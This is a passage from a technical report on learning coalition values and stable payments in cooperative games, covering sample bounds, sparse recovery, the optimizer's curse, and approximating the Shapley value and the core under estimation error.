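The agents didn't need to learn everyone's quality. In one of the ten-agent settings, agents using value of perfect information still gave their potential partner's true quality level a probability of at most a half in 82 of the 90 ordered pairs of agents. They had learned enough to find good partners and had little reason to learn more about the others.

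How the agents negotiated also affected what they learned. In most settings, agents that negotiated at length in every round earned two to four times as much over the whole run as agents limited to one proposal per round. But once the agents that negotiated at length had reached a stable arrangement, they had little reason to try another. In runs with five agents and no prior knowledge, agents limited to one proposal per round were earning slightly more by the end, 1,611 per round compared with 1,503.

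Knowledge about types also carries over to new tasks. In another test, five bandits committed small robberies for 400 rounds and then had 100 rounds in which the right three could rob a train. The agents using value of perfect information did best in both phases. Records of each gang's earnings from small robberies would have been much less useful for choosing the train robbers.

These results come from small simulated markets, and the researchers couldn't compute the optimal strategy for comparison. The agents also ignore what they could learn from one another's offers. None of them tries to mislead the others, whereas a real subcontractor might work unusually hard on a first job and then demand a larger share.

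### Why untried coalitions are unpredictable without assumptions

Someone who can't run new trials has to predict the values of untried coalitions from past results. The usual standard is that these predictions should be *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, they are right for all but a fraction ε of coalitions drawn in the same way as the sample.

If the values can be anything, even this standard usually can't be met. Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2019), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, study people who have preferences about which groups to join. In their proof, a person's opinion of some groups implies nothing about their opinion of another. A sample of manageable size therefore can't determine the preferences when there are exponentially many possible groups.

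The same is true of coalition values that follow no pattern, and knowing that adding members never lowers a coalition's value doesn't help much. In Aziz and de Keijzer's games, for example, coalitions of fewer than half the agents are worth 0 and coalitions of more than half are worth 1. With twenty agents, each of the 184,756 coalitions of exactly ten could be worth either 0 or 1, whatever the others are worth. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) cites an earlier proof by Procaccia and Rosenschein that learning games with only these two values generally takes exponentially many samples.

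### Assumptions that make prediction possible

The simplest useful assumption is that each agent $i$ contributes a fixed amount $w_i$ to any coalition it joins. With twenty agents, there are only twenty numbers to learn. But this *additive* model leaves out any benefit from cooperation. In the delivery example at the beginning of the report, each company saves nothing alone, so the model predicts that every coalition saves nothing.

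A *pairwise* model adds a term for each pair that works together:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}w_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}w_{ij}.$$

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so there are 210 numbers to learn, one for each agent and one for each pair. Balcan and colleagues prove that the pair terms can be learned efficiently, because each past result gives one linear equation and a computer can solve the equations together.

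For the delivery companies, the pair terms are the pairs' savings of 0.76, 0.24 and 0.01, so the model predicts that all three companies together would save the sum, 1.01. The true figure is 0.88. Data on pairs alone can't reveal this 15% overestimate, which probably arises because some of the pairs' savings overlap.

Somchaya Liemhetcharat and Manuela Veloso proposed *synergy graphs*, which place agents in a network and assume that agents work better together the closer they are in it. A pair's performance is the sum of the two agents' skills, multiplied by a factor that decreases with the distance between them. A team's performance is the average over its pairs.

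Suppose A is linked to B and B to C, their skills are 10, 6 and 8, and the factor is one divided by the distance. A and B then score 16, B and C score 14, and A and C, who are two links apart, score (10 + 8)/2 = 9. The full team scores 13, so adding C to A and B lowers the score. The network also limits how badly an untried pair can fit together. If A and C each work well with B, they can't be more than two links apart. This limit lets the model predict pairs that have never met, but the prediction is wrong when two people who both get along with a third strongly dislike each other.

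In practice, the skills vary from one job to the next, and the skills and the network aren't known in advance. Liemhetcharat and Veloso's learning algorithm makes random changes to the network, looking for a version that fits past results from teams of two and three.

Neural networks can represent more complicated effects. In a *graph neural network*, each agent is a node with a description, such as a carrier's location and number of trucks. Linked nodes repeatedly exchange information, and the network can then combine the results into one prediction for the whole group. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, recommended such networks for modelling interactions among agents, but knew of no work that had used them for complex or uncertain strategic interactions.

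A neural network can apply what it learned from some carriers to others with similar descriptions. It can't account for anything the descriptions leave out, such as two managers who refuse to share data. A good fit to past results is weak evidence that the network will predict new coalitions well, so users would have to test it on coalitions kept out of the training data.

| Model | What the data must determine for 20 agents | What the model assumes |
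| --- | --- | --- |
| Types | Each agent's type | Everyone knows the results for each combination of types |
| Additive | 20 contributions | Partners don't affect one another |
| Pairwise | 210 contributions | No effect requires three or more agents |
| Synergy graph | 20 skill levels and a network | Distance in the network determines how well agents work together |
| Sparse contributions | A few contributions out of a long list | Most coalitions on the list add nothing |
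| Neural network | Often thousands of weights | The agents' descriptions include what matters |

Learning can be impractical even with enough data. Balcan and colleagues show that some models are easy to fit, including one in which a coalition earns the payment for the most valuable task its members are strong enough to do. For other models, even finding values that match the sample is computationally hard. One such model describes a game by rules such as "add 7 if agents 1 and 2 are present and agent 3 is not." The hardness results depend on unproven conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

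### Learning payments without learning values

Some decisions don't require predictions for every coalition. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) points out that finding a solution can take far less data than learning the game. For example, someone can pick the best of 100 randomly sampled coalitions without modeling the values, and the chance that the next random coalition is better is at most 1 in 101.

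Balcan and colleagues apply the same idea to payments. They call a division *probably stable* if a coalition drawn at random would be dissatisfied with a probability of at most ε. Given m sampled coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and their values, they find the lowest payments that would satisfy all of them:

$$\min\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S_j}x_i\ge v(S_j)\;\text{ for }j=1,\dots,m,\qquad x_i\ge 0.$$

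Their program omits the condition $x_i \ge 0$, which is needed because the program could otherwise give an arbitrarily negative payoff to an agent who appears in no sampled coalition. The condition doesn't raise the total payoff above what full stability requires, as long as each agent's value alone is at least zero.

The core has a requirement for every coalition, and this program keeps only some of them, so its payments never total more than full stability would require. If the core is not empty, the payments total at most v(N), the value of the grand coalition. The agents can divide anything left over, because raising someone's payment never gives a group a new reason to leave. If the core is empty, the agents may need outside money, but no more than the *cost of stability*, the smallest subsidy that would make a stable division possible.

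The method works even for the game with twenty agents in which each coalition of ten is worth either 0 or 1. Paying each agent 0.1 satisfies every coalition, and nobody has to know which coalitions of ten are worth 1. The payments total 2 and the agents together earn only 1, so an outsider would have to pay the rest. But any stable division would need a total of at least 20/11 (about 1.82), because every coalition of eleven is worth 1.

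### How many samples the payments need

Jha and Zick prove that payments that satisfy every sampled coalition are probably stable if the number of samples is greater than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where α is a constant and d measures how flexible the possible solutions are. For n payments, d is at most n, because each coalition's requirement is a linear inequality in those n numbers. The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of coalitions doubles with each new agent.

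The theorem doesn't specify α, but a counting argument gives a usable figure. Since there are n unknown payments, at most n of the sampled coalitions determine the solution. Suppose the payments determined by some n samples would leave more than a fraction ε of coalitions dissatisfied. The probability that the other m − n samples all happen to be satisfied is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-n}$. Adding this up over every way of choosing n samples from m shows that the method fails with a probability of at most

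$$\binom{m}{n}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-n}.$$

For twenty agents, about 2,300 samples are enough to be 99% sure that no more than 5% of coalitions would be dissatisfied. At one second per valuation, valuing the samples takes 38 minutes, while valuing every coalition would take 12 days.

The guarantee covers only coalitions that are likely under the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose the three delivery companies have records only for companies 1 and 3, which save 0.24 together, and companies 2 and 3, which save 0.01. The program can satisfy both pairs with payments totalling 0.24. If the companies share the remaining 0.64 equally, companies 1 and 2 together get at most 0.66. They could save 0.76 without company 3, so they would leave, even though the payments are stable against both recorded pairs.

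Balcan and colleagues argue that the coalitions people have formed in the past are a good guide to those they will form later. This is reasonable for staff who always work in pairs, but less so for agents looking for a better deal, who may consider groups they have never tried. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent, whereas agents who are learning choose each coalition based on earlier results.

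Even for likely coalitions, the bound limits how many are dissatisfied but not how much they could gain by leaving. With twenty agents and all coalitions equally likely, a 5% bound allows more than 52,000 dissatisfied coalitions, and one of those could gain a great deal.

### Learning stable groups when money can't change hands

Students choosing project partners usually can't pay someone to join their group. A division into groups is then stable if no set of students would all prefer to form their own group. Jha and Zick prove that the number of samples again needs to grow only in proportion to the number of people, provided some algorithm always finds a division that no sampled group would object to.

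Such a division can be impossible to identify from the data, because it has to put each person in some group, and the sample might not include the opinions of that group's members. A payment, by contrast, can always be raised until a sampled group is satisfied.

Igarashi and colleagues show that whether an algorithm can find a probably stable division from sampled coalitions depends on the network of links between players. They assume that a group can form only if links between its members connect them all. If the network has no cycles, an algorithm can find a probably stable division from a modest sample in polynomial time, even if it doesn't know the network. Finding a fully stable division on such a network is computationally intractable even with complete information. If the network has even one cycle, then for some sampling distributions no algorithm can find a probably stable division.

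### Finding the few coalitions that matter

Sometimes the records don't even show what each coalition earned. A company may know which teams worked each day and its total income, but not how much each team brought in. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation*, models the total in round t as

$$Y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{m}X_{tj}\,\theta_j+\text{noise}.$$

Each of the m candidate coalitions has an unknown contribution $\theta_j$, and $X_{tj}$ is 1 if candidate j was active in round t and 0 otherwise. The model is *sparse*, meaning that only K of the m contributions are nonzero, with K much smaller than m.

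Suppose there are four candidate teams, two of which work each day. Team A contributes 10, team B contributes 4, and teams C and D contribute nothing. Over six days without noise, the company sees these totals:

| Teams at work | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total income | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Averaging the income over the days each team worked gives 11.3 for A, 7.3 for B and 4.7 each for C and D, which credits C and D with their partners' work.

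Majumdar's greedy method avoids this by adding one team at a time. It starts with A, the team whose working days best match the income. With A alone, the best-fitting contribution is 11.3, which leaves 2.7 unexplained on the day A worked with B and 4 on each of B's other two days. B best matches what remains, so the method adds B and estimates both contributions again. It gets 10 for A and 4 for B, which explains all the income.

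The alternative is the *lasso*, which estimates all the contributions at once by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(Y_t-\sum_j X_{tj}\theta_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

over T rounds. The penalty λ pushes small contributions to zero. The lasso may keep some coalitions that contribute nothing, but Majumdar shows that under suitable conditions their number is at most a constant times K.

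After either method, an ordinary search algorithm looks for the best coalition structure. This search can be much smaller after the greedy method, because it includes only the coalitions that method selected.

### What the sparse method requires

According to Majumdar, the number of rounds needs to grow only as K log m, where m is the number of coalitions considered and K is the number that matter. Twenty agents can form 6,195 coalitions of up to four members. If ten of these matter, K log m is about 87. Considering coalitions of every size raises m to 1,048,575 but K log m to only about 139. These figures are not sample sizes, since each has to be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

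The candidates' activity must not overlap too much. The overlap between two candidates is the number of rounds in which both were active, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of rounds in which each was active. For the greedy method, Majumdar requires every overlap to be below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number of relevant coalitions. In the example with four teams, each overlap equals the limit of 1/3, so the method can succeed even when the condition narrowly fails. With ten relevant coalitions, the limit is about 0.05. Two teams that always work on the same days have an overlap of 1, and no method can separate their contributions using these data.

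The lasso needs a weaker condition of the same kind. The greedy method also needs every relevant contribution to be large enough to distinguish from the noise.

Majumdar argues that about K log m random rounds will usually meet the overlap conditions. But the proof requires the measured overlaps to be accurate to within about 1/K, and under its own error bound that takes on the order of K² log m rounds, which is ten times as many when there are ten relevant coalitions. Results for other kinds of random data achieve K log m, so a different proof may reach the smaller figure here.

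Each relevant coalition must also be active often enough. Twenty agents can form at most twenty separate coalitions at a time, so if they tried all 6,195 candidates equally often, each would be active in at most one round in 310. After 87 rounds, about three-quarters of the candidates would never have been active. The constant in front of K log m must therefore be large when the relevant coalitions are rare.

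A candidate that has never been active gets an estimate of zero, so the basic method separates the contributions of tried coalitions but doesn't predict the values of untried ones. It can predict some of these if the candidates are features instead of whole coalitions. For example, a feature for agents 1 and 2 could be active whenever both are in the same group, whoever else is there. Its estimated contribution would then apply to untried groups that include both. This is the pairwise model with most of the terms set to zero, and it can be extended to trios. But these features tend to overlap more, because a trio is never active without its three pairs.

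Majumdar concludes that the greedy method finds the best coalition structure with high probability. Even if it finds the right coalitions, however, it could choose the wrong structure, because their contributions are still estimates. If the best structure is worth 100 and the next best 99, a small error can reverse their order.

For the lasso, the proven upper bound on the lost value is proportional to $K\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Majumdar also claims that the lasso beats plain averaging. The four-team example makes this plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it, because the upper bound on the lasso's loss is higher than the lower bound on averaging's loss. The paper has no experiments that would settle the question.

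The list of candidates grows exponentially with the number of agents if it includes every coalition. The greedy method compares each candidate with the data at every step, which takes on the order of T × m × K operations. Each comparison is simple arithmetic and much faster than solving a routing problem, so the full list would be feasible for twenty agents. With forty agents, the full list would have about a trillion entries, while a limit of four members per coalition would reduce it to 102,090. If the shorter list omits a coalition that matters, the method can't find it and may attribute its earnings to other coalitions that tend to be active at the same time.

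## How errors in estimated values affect coalition choice and payment

Agents who rely on estimated values may form the wrong coalitions, expect too much from the ones they form, or agree on payments that some group of agents would do better to reject. The damage depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size, because some errors cancel and others add up.

### The loss from choosing with wrong values

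Suppose the estimated value w(S) of every coalition is within e of its exact value v(S). The agents choose the structure C with the highest estimated total, but the best structure is really C*. If |C| is the number of coalitions in C, then

$$v(C^*)\le w(C^*)+e|C^*|\le w(C)+e|C^*|\le v(C)+e\,(|C^*|+|C|).$$

The middle step holds because C has the highest estimate, and the other two hold because each coalition's estimate is off by at most e. The agents therefore lose at most e times the total number of coalitions in the two structures. A structure of n agents has at most n coalitions, so the loss is at most 2ne.

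The maximum loss is actually smaller than that, because a coalition that belongs to both structures adds the same error to both totals, and the errors cancel. Each agent outside these shared coalitions has a partner in at least one of the two structures, so at most 1.5n coalitions affect the comparison, and the agents lose at most 1.5ne. If they also know exactly what each of them earns alone, the limit falls to ne.

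Even a small error can change the choice. In this example, three carriers save nothing alone, and legal costs make it unattractive for all three to merge:

| Coalition | Exact saving | Estimated saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carriers 1 and 2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Carriers 1 and 3 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Carriers 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 8 | 8 |

Each estimate is off by at most 0.6, but these errors lead carrier 1 to join carrier 3 instead of carrier 2. The total loss is 1, within the limit of 1.2 for two pairs. If partners split their savings equally, however, carrier 2 alone loses 5, while carrier 1 loses 0.5 and carrier 3 gains 4.5.

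A planner that returns a usable plan never overestimates a coalition's value. Suppose values are not negative and the plan always earns at least a fraction 1 − a of the exact value. Then

$$v(C)\ge w(C)\ge w(C^*)\ge(1-a)\,v(C^*),$$

so the agents lose at most a fraction a of the best total. If their search guarantees only a structure within a factor k of the highest estimated total, they still get at least (1 − a)/k of the best. With plans that earn at least 80% of the exact value and a search factor of 2, the guarantee is 40%.

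As with the greedy procedure, a guarantee on costs gives a weaker guarantee on savings. If the best joint routes would cut two carriers' combined costs from 100 to 96, routes 3% more expensive than the best would save only about 1 instead of 4.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Estimates based on samples or forecasts can be too high as well as too low. Suppose three coalitions are each worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, comes from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who gave the effect that name in 2006.

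With more estimates, the highest one overshoots further. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overshoot as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

| Agents | Coalitions | Expected largest error, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 4.9 |

Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the bounds on the agents' loss can hold only with some probability. Twenty agents would have to set e at about 5.5 standard deviations to be 96% sure that every coalition's estimated value is within e of its true value.

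The coalition with the largest error doesn't always have the highest estimate. If one coalition is far better than the rest, it will probably have the highest estimate even with an ordinary error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates are close.

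The estimated value of a chosen coalition structure can combine overestimates of several coalitions. Suppose twenty carriers will form ten pairs, no pair saves anything, and each pair's estimated savings have an independent error with a standard deviation of $1,000. The carriers can be paired in 19 ways without repeating a pair, as in the rounds of a round-robin tournament. The total error of each of these structures has a standard deviation of about $3,160, and the highest of the 19 totals averages about $5,800. The carriers can choose from many more structures, so if they choose the one with the highest estimate, they will on average overestimate their savings by at least $5,800.

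Auctions show a similar effect with real money, since the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of this "winner's curse". The review reports that winning bids in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

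### Shrinking the estimates

If the agents know what similar coalitions have earned, they can move each estimate towards that average. Suppose past values have mean m and variance τ², and the error of the new estimate w has variance σ². When both distributions are normal, the best estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(w-m).$$

Suppose pairs of carriers have saved 10 on average, with a variance of 4. A rough calculation with an error variance of 16 puts one pair's saving at 15, and a careful one with an error variance of 1 puts another's at 13. The formula lowers the first estimate to 11 and the second only to 12.4, so the second pair is the better choice. Without this correction, the carriers would tend to choose pairs they know little about. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper in which Denrell and Liu found that the top performer can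 predictably be the wrong choice when extreme results are a sign of unreliability.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that shrunken estimates need no further correction for selection if the true values come from the assumed distribution. They do need correction if the agents estimate the same merger many times and keep only the favorable results.

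They also simulated three cases in which the assumptions fail:

- The assumed average is wrong. Suppose carriers move every estimate halfway towards 10, the average for pairs. A group of four with an estimate of 24 drops to 17, while two pairs estimated at 11 each drop only from 22 to 21 in total. The carriers would now choose the pairs, simply because they used the wrong average for the larger group.
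- Exceptional values are more common than a normal distribution allows. Shrinkage then pulls the best coalitions down too far.
- The agents selected on something else as well. They might choose a coalition for both its savings and its speed but correct only the estimated savings.

To make shrinkage more robust, Mudd and colleagues let its strength vary from one estimate to the next. They tested this on 167 online experiments that Meta had repeated. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the first result unadjusted, and their version reduced it by 21%. Coalitions often have much less history than a company that constantly runs experiments, so their agents would know less about which average to shrink estimates toward.

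The best correction also depends on the agents' goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that different corrections are needed for estimating the value of the chosen option, estimating the value of the best option, and minimizing the loss from a wrong choice. It also notes that standard methods fail when the top two options are equally good. If the agents only need a realistic budget for the coalition they have chosen, they can estimate its value again from new data. The new estimate has no selection bias because it was not used to make the choice.

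### Payments that are stable under the estimates

If the payments are in the core of the estimated game, every group S receives at least its estimated value w(S). Since w(S) is at least v(S) − e, where v(S) is the group's true value and e is the maximum estimation error, no group could gain more than e by leaving.

The payments add up to w(N), the estimated value of the grand coalition N, but N may earn up to e less. If the agents share the shortfall equally, any smaller group bears only part of it, so no group can gain as much as 2e by leaving. If the estimates are never too high, there is no shortfall.

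In the earlier example of three agents whose pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70, the core is empty if all three together earn 119 instead of 120. If they agreed on payments of 50, 40 and 30 and share the shortfall of 1 equally, each pair could gain only two-thirds of a unit by leaving, and no other division would make the largest such gain smaller. An error that empties the core may therefore barely increase any agent's incentive to leave. Airiau defends the ε-core on the related ground that a small gain may not justify the cost of building a new coalition.

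Random errors are a bigger problem when there are many coalitions. Suppose each of twenty agents adds 10 to any coalition it joins, so paying everyone 10 is in the core. The estimated core is empty if the agents can be split into two groups whose estimated values add up to more than the estimate for the grand coalition. There are 524,287 ways to split them. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the largest combined error across these splits will be about 6.7, and the agents would almost certainly conclude that there is no stable way to divide the payoff.

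If each estimated value is within e of the exact value, an outsider who wants the agents to stay together could add e to every payment in the estimated core. Each group then gets at least its exact value. With n agents, this costs the outsider ne, plus any amount by which the agents' joint earnings fall short of the estimate. If the estimated core is empty, the subsidy may have to be much larger. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) proves that the subsidy needed in a superadditive game is at most √n − 1 times the grand coalition's value, or four times that value for 25 agents.

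### How errors change the Shapley value

If each estimated coalition value is within e of the true value, the estimated difference between any two is off by at most 2e. An agent's Shapley value is an average of such differences, so its error is also at most 2e. The error comes close to this limit only if the estimates are too high for every coalition that includes the agent and too low for every coalition that doesn't.

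Independent errors in coalition estimates mostly cancel in the Shapley value. With twenty agents, if each coalition's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in an agent's Shapley value has a standard deviation of only 0.09. Almost all of this error comes from three coalitions: the agent alone, all the agents together, and all the agents except that one. Estimating these three more carefully therefore improves accuracy the most. Random errors do much less harm to the Shapley value than to the core, where overestimating a single coalition can rule out a division of the total value.

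Errors with a common cause don't cancel. If a planner does worse on larger problems, for example, it may understate the contribution of every agent that joins late. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) considers payments based on a characteristic function learned from data. The 2e limit applies to such payments only if the learned values are accurate for every coalition, including untried ones.

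### Estimating Shapley values from a few coalitions

*Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives a standard guarantee for averaging an agent's marginal contributions over K random joining orders. If every marginal contribution is between −R and R, the probability that an agent's estimate is off by δ or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{K\delta^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

To cover all n agents at once, the allowed probability of failure has to be divided by n.

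Suppose twenty agents earn 100 together and no smaller group earns more. To be 95% sure that every share is within 1, the formula requires about 134,000 joining orders. Each order involves twenty coalitions, so this would take up to 2.7 million valuations, although there are only about 1 million possible coalitions. Allowing an error of 5 reduces the maximum to about 107,000 valuations, but the average share is only 5.

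Errors in estimated values matter more as shares get smaller. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) finds that the value of one dataset among I others typically shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I. The sampling error has to shrink faster than this to be small relative to the value.

In practice, sampling is usually much more accurate than the guarantee implies, because the guarantee also covers contributions that swing between the two extremes. If an agent's contributions have a standard deviation of 5, sampling 1,000 orders estimates its share with a standard error of about 0.16.

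*A Randomized Method for the Shapley Value for the Voting Game* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) avoids valuing coalitions one by one. In a weighted voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a quota q, and 0 otherwise. An agent of weight w changes the coalition's value only if the agents that joined before it have a combined weight of at least q − w but less than q. For each possible number of earlier agents, the method uses a normal distribution to approximate the probability that their combined weight falls in this range. It then averages these probabilities, so its running time is proportional to the number of agents.

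Fatima and colleagues report errors of at most about 20%, and below 5% in most cases. The errors were smaller for heavier agents, higher quotas and larger groups. But these percentages come from a formula for sampling error, not from a comparison with exact Shapley values.

The method also uses the wrong variance. If one agent's weight has variance ν, the total weight of X agents has variance Xν, but the paper uses ν/X. Suppose 100 agents have an average weight of 10 and a variance of 1. An agent of weight 5 should have a Shapley value of about 0.005. The published formula gives 0.01 if the quota is 502 and almost 0 if it is 508. Using the correct variance would fix this error without making the method slower.

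More recent methods get more information from each valuation. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simple model to a sample of coalition values and calculate the model's Shapley values exactly. They then estimate the Shapley values of the model's errors from sampled coalitions and add the two results. This works because the Shapley values of a sum of games are the sums of the games' Shapley values. To keep the estimates right on average, they correct each model using coalitions that were not used to fit it.

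They tested this on eight datasets, where the players were the inputs to a prediction model and the value of a group was the model's output. Each method could value 40 coalitions per player. The table gives the square root of the average relative squared error:

| Method | How it works | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation SHAP | Averages marginal contributions over joining orders | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | Fits a linear model to sampled coalitions | 3.0% |
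| Leverage SHAP | Fits a linear model to a better-chosen sample | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | Fits decision trees, then corrects for what they missed | 1.2% |

At 40 valuations per agent, twenty agents would need 800 valuations, which would take about 13 minutes at one second each. However, the method's guarantee depends on how well the model fits, and nobody has shown that decision trees predict routing costs as well as they predict these outputs. With very small samples, the tree method did worse than Kernel SHAP.

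### Estimating core payments from a few coalitions

Since the core may be empty, sampling methods usually aim for the *least core*, the ε-core with the smallest ε for which it is non-empty. Finding it exactly requires solving a linear program with a constraint for every coalition. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) solve the same program with constraints for only a random sample of coalitions.

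A sample whose size is proportional to n/δ² is provably enough to ensure, with high probability, that at most a fraction δ of coalitions could gain more than the least core's ε by leaving. This result extends probably stable payments to games with an empty core and a fixed total to share.

A second result needs a sample that grows only with log n, if the agents accept a slightly larger ε. But the sample size also depends on the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest coalition values. When values are savings, a single agent is worth 0, so the result gives no finite sample size.

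The *nucleolus* is the single division in the least core that minimizes the largest gain any coalition could make by leaving, then the second largest, and so on. Yan and Procaccia prove that even approximating it can require sampling exponentially many coalitions. In tests with 10 to 14 players, estimates from small samples satisfied almost all the least-core constraints, but the nucleolus estimates were wrong for most coalitions even with much larger samples.

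A guarantee that holds for most coalitions may not hold for the one that matters. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give an example with four useful players, who contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two "distractors", who contribute 5 each. The useful players earn a bonus of 60 if all four are present without a distractor. Together they are worth 100, but adding both distractors reduces the total to 50.

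Suppose a sample includes every group except the one made up of the four useful players. The sample then fits a game in which a group's value is the sum of its members' contributions, so the linear program pays the players 6, 8, 12, 14, 5 and 5. These payments satisfy 61 of the 62 groups smaller than the whole, but the four useful players could gain 60 by leaving. When the program includes all the constraints, the most any group can gain by leaving is 30, and the distractors together must pay 20. The Shapley value doesn't expose the distractors either, since it pays them 3 each.

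Kera and colleagues also point out that the sampling guarantee applies to ε and not to the individual payments. Many divisions can share the same ε, and in this example one solver returned a division that paid 5 to one of two identical distractors and charged the other 25. The division with the smallest sum of squared payments charges each of them 10.

In larger games, they scored how well the payments identified the distractors, with 1 as a perfect score. That rule scored 1 with every coalition, 0.97 with half of them and 0.88 with a tenth, and it remained almost perfect at identifying the useful players.

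One proposed method approximates the nucleolus using every coalition. For 16 players, it took 5 seconds, compared with 36 minutes for an exact solver. Neither time includes valuing the 65,534 coalitions, which would take about 18 hours at one second each, so the method helps most when coalition values are quick to compute.

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to set payments without solving a linear program. The basic method starts with equal payments and draws random coalitions. If a coalition receives too little, the method raises its members' payments equally, then adjusts everyone's payments to restore the total. An advanced version also searches for the smallest ε.

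The basic method converges slowly in the worst case. The bound on a group's remaining shortfall is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The method also doesn't allow negative payments, so it couldn't charge the distractors.

Gemp and colleagues tested the advanced version on 2,500 voting games with 100 agents, giving it the same running time as Yan and Procaccia's method. Coalitions usually had less to gain by leaving under its payments, although the older method sometimes did better when the quota was near half the expected total weight. The researchers measured this gain on 50,000 random coalitions out of 2¹⁰⁰, so they could have missed one with much more to gain. As in the tests of SALDAE, the results of the comparison might also differ if each valuation required solving a routing problem.

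### When agents dispute or misreport the estimates

Two agents can honestly estimate different values for the same coalition. If every estimate is within e of the exact value, theirs can differ by up to 2e. Payments that are stable under one agent's estimates may then seem up to 2e too low to a group that uses the other's. An exit fee of 2e would keep such a group from leaving over a difference in estimates, but it would also discourage groups with a real reason to leave.

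The agents could instead use the median of several estimates. With three estimates, one false figure can't move the median outside the range of the two honest ones, but it can move an average outside that range. Neither method works if two of the three agents lie together.

False estimates are particularly hard to detect for coalitions that never form. In the delivery example at the beginning of the report, company 3's Shapley value is 0.08. If it overstates its savings with company 1 and with company 2 by 0.10 each, its share rises to 0.115, and the other two lose 0.017 each. The three companies still save 0.88 together, so the result gives no reason to suspect the overstatement.

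The other companies could ask for a set of routes that achieves the claimed saving of 0.34. Such routes would prove that companies 1 and 3 can save at least that much, but none exist if the best possible saving is 0.24. Company 3 could also lie by understating what companies 1 and 2 can save without it. Those two can respond with a better plan, and a relaxation can give an upper bound on any further saving. Neither check works if a company hides deliveries or invents new ones, because every plan would then be based on false data.

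The limits of 2ne on the loss from a wrong choice and 2e on the error in a Shapley value hold for deliberate misreports as well as mistakes, provided the reported values stay within e of the true values. Shrinkage and the cancelling of random errors offer much less protection against misreports. An agent that wants a larger share has a reason to overstate the value of every coalition it belongs to and understate the value of all the others, which changes its Shapley value the most.
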